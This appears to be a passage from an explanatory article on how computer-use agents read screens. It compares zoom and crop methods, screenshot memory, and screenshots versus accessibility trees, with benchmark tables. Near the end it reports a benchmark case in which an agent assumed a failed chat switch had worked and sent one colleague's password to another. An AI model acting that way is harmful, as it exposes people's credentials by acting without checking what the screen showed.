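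The gain is small for such a strong push, though. Because attention uses exponentials, the change multiplied the chosen tokens' weight relative to the rest by

exp(5.5 + 5.5) ≈ 60,000.

An ordinary second look at an enlarged crop raised the same model's scores by 2 to 10 points, so stronger attention probably explains only part of the effect of zooming.

The team's own method, InnerZoom, is less forceful. It selects the most promising regions from a middle layer and retrieves a more detailed version of them from the vision encoder, which normally merges neighbouring patches before passing them on. It then feeds this detail into four later layers while the model is still computing its answer. The table compares InnerZoom with a model trained on the same data, with and without a second look.

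| Benchmark | One look | Two looks | InnerZoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Vision | 34.0% | 36.4% | 40.2% |
| OSWorld-G | 58.3% | 62.8% | 64.7% |
| OSWorld-G-Refine | 67.2% | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 62.6% | 67.3% | 66.2% |

Compared with a single look, two looks took 1.56 to 1.94 times as long and InnerZoom took 1.18 to 1.27 times as long. InnerZoom did worse than two looks on ScreenSpot-Pro, which Liu and colleagues attribute to very wide, dual-screen images. That makes sense, because InnerZoom can recover detail that the encoder has merged but not detail that resizing has removed. It also requires extra training and access to the model's internals, so developers can't add it to Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

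### When the crop cuts off the caption

A crop that makes the target clearer can remove the information that qualifies it. Suppose the green number on the 4K dashboard is 900 pixels wide, and the caption starts 40 pixels to its right and is 420 pixels long. The caption then runs from 490 to 910 pixels to the right of the number's center. The table shows the result when an agent crops around the number twice, halving the width and height each time, and sends each image to Claude's standard tier.

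| View | Reaches this far right of the number's middle | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Full screenshot | To the edge of the screen | 9 pixels tall |
| First crop, 1,920 × 1,080 | 960 pixels | 18 pixels tall |
| Second crop, 960 × 540 | 480 pixels | Gone |

The first crop doubles the caption's height, but the second leaves a large, sharp "99.98%" with no date or region. DiMo-GUI's stopping rule would probably prevent the second crop, since two guesses at a number this large should fall well within 734 pixels of each other, a sixth of the screen's diagonal. R-VLM would also keep the caption. Its crop would be five times the number's width, which is more than the whole screen, so it would keep the full width and the caption's letters would be no wider than before.

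InnerZoom doesn't remove anything, but it strengthens only the regions it selects. The attention test is riskier for the caption, which had 0.65% of the attention in the earlier example. If the test's method favoured only the number's tokens, the caption's share would fall to about 0.00003%.

An agent can reduce the risk by keeping the full screenshot alongside the crop. It can also crop to a whole panel instead of a fixed distance around the target. Choi and colleagues' program does this when it stores images of past actions, expanding each crop to the smallest window, panel or dialog that contains the change. On the dashboard, such a crop would keep the number and caption together if they share a panel, but it would still leave out a filter elsewhere on the page.

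### Past screenshots as memory

Choi and colleagues used their stored images to give an agent examples from earlier recorded tasks. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld with no examples, with full past screenshots, and with crops of those screenshots. Their complete system, AGMem, also limits its search to recordings of similar tasks. If a separate check finds that the agent has gone wrong, AGMem blocks the agent's next action and shows it examples of recovery.

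| Examples from memory | Tasks completed | Misunderstood screen | Hidden operation not found | Misplaced click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Crops | 25.8% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| AGMem | 27.2% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

Full past screenshots slightly reduced misunderstandings of the screen, but agents missed more hidden menu operations and misplaced more clicks. Choi and colleagues think the irrelevant parts of the screenshots distracted the agents. In one task, an agent that had to add a transition to a slide guessed the wrong menu when it had no examples. With a full past screenshot, it knew to use an icon in the sidebar but clicked in the wrong place. With a crop of the sidebar, it found the right icon.

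With crops alone, agents still misplaced more clicks than with no memory at all. A click is labelled misplaced only if the agent had chosen the right target, so part of this increase may come from agents choosing the right target more often.

Misunderstood screens fell sharply only with AGMem. Choi and colleagues attribute the drop to the narrower search, but the recovery check could also explain it, and they did not test the two separately. On a sample of 50 web tasks, the agent completed 2% with or without AGMem.

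These images can remind an agent to open the dashboard's filter panel, but they can't tell it which filter is on today.

### Zoom commands in current products

The 17 built-in tools that let Claude operate a desktop now include zoom, and Claude decides when to use it. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, Claude zooms when someone asks about text it can't read at normal size, such as a tab title or a status bar. If it doesn't, the recommended fix is to ask about a specific area instead of the whole screen. Claude might therefore not enlarge the caption when asked "Is the service up?", but it probably would when asked "When did this figure last update?"

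Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends zoom for crowded screens. It also reports that cutting screenshots into tiles and sending them separately did not improve click accuracy, so an agent still has to choose the right area to enlarge. Those tests covered Claude 4.6 and 4.7 models and did not measure reading.

OpenAI instead recommends sending the full-resolution screenshot, up to 10.24 million pixels. In its example for GPT-6 Astra, the model has no separate zoom command, but it writes Python code that can display any image, so it could crop a screenshot itself.

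Anthropic and OpenAI both advise checking the screen after acting. Claude usually ends a group of actions with a screenshot, and Anthropic suggests that the harness attach one when Claude doesn't. OpenAI's example also tells GPT-6 Astra to inspect the screen before it acts. These checks can catch a failed click, but an agent may look only for the result of its click and still ignore the caption.

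### Screenshots compared with structured text

Removing screenshots can make a capable agent much less accurate. In *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark of browser tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 59.2% when it received only the page's code, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 67.1% to 51.2%.

The results of *Beyond Pixels* (2025) don't conflict with those of WebForge, although the two papers seem to disagree. An agent in *Beyond Pixels* succeeded about 68% of the time with screenshots and accompanying text, and 62% with the text alone. The paper takes this as a sign that the text was more useful than the image. But the true effect of removing the image could be anything from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 7, a range that includes the losses in WebForge.

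The benefit also depends on the model. *Read More, Think More* (2026) took agents that used an accessibility tree and either added screenshots or replaced the tree with more detailed page code. Stronger models gained more from screenshots. Within a model family, switching to page code tended to hurt smaller models' performance more, while allowing more reasoning helped models use the code. On the DashboardQA test, adding an accessibility tree more than tripled Gemini 2.5 Pro's score but lowered the score of OpenAI's computer-use agent.

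No such comparison seems to exist for the newest models, although Shen and colleagues built OS-Omni so that others could run one.

### The cost of more text

In *Beyond Pixels*, the code for a page averaged about 140,000 tokens, roughly 90 times as many as the shrunken dashboard screenshot. For 42% of pages, the code didn't fit in the model's context window.

Accessibility trees are shorter but still add thousands of tokens per step, according to *OSWorld-Human* (2025). They also take time to generate, especially for programs with many elements, such as the LibreOffice office suite. Overall, the trees made tasks much slower, though they may help agents finish sooner in some programs, such as the image editor GIMP.

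Developers can shorten the text, but they may remove something the task requires. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) found that visible text mattered most on one benchmark, while tags and attributes, which can record a control's type and state, contributed more on another. A filter designed for one kind of task may discard what another needs. The tree in *Read More, Think More* concentrates on interactive elements. A similar tree for the dashboard might keep the Region menu and drop the caption because it isn't interactive.

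### What each source leaves out

*OSWorld-Human* notes that an accessibility tree can include elements hidden on screen. The tree may therefore reveal a filter inside a closed panel, which zooming in cannot do. Screenshots also miss some drop-down menus, which open outside the captured part of the browser. For these menus, Anthropic recommends using the keyboard or the page's code.

The screenshot, in turn, shows things the tree may lack. *Building Browser Agents* warns that a tree may not show which element lies on top, so an agent could try to press a button that a dialog covers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend using images alongside the tree because the tree has missing descriptions. *Tactile* tries text recognised in the screenshot, together with its position, as a third source between the tree and the model's own view of the image.

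Even complete information doesn't guarantee a correct action. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to message two colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open a chat with Mark, but its command was faulty and Mike's chat stayed open. Although the page information it received showed this, the agent assumed the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

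A second source can also override a correct reading, as happened with text fields in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*.
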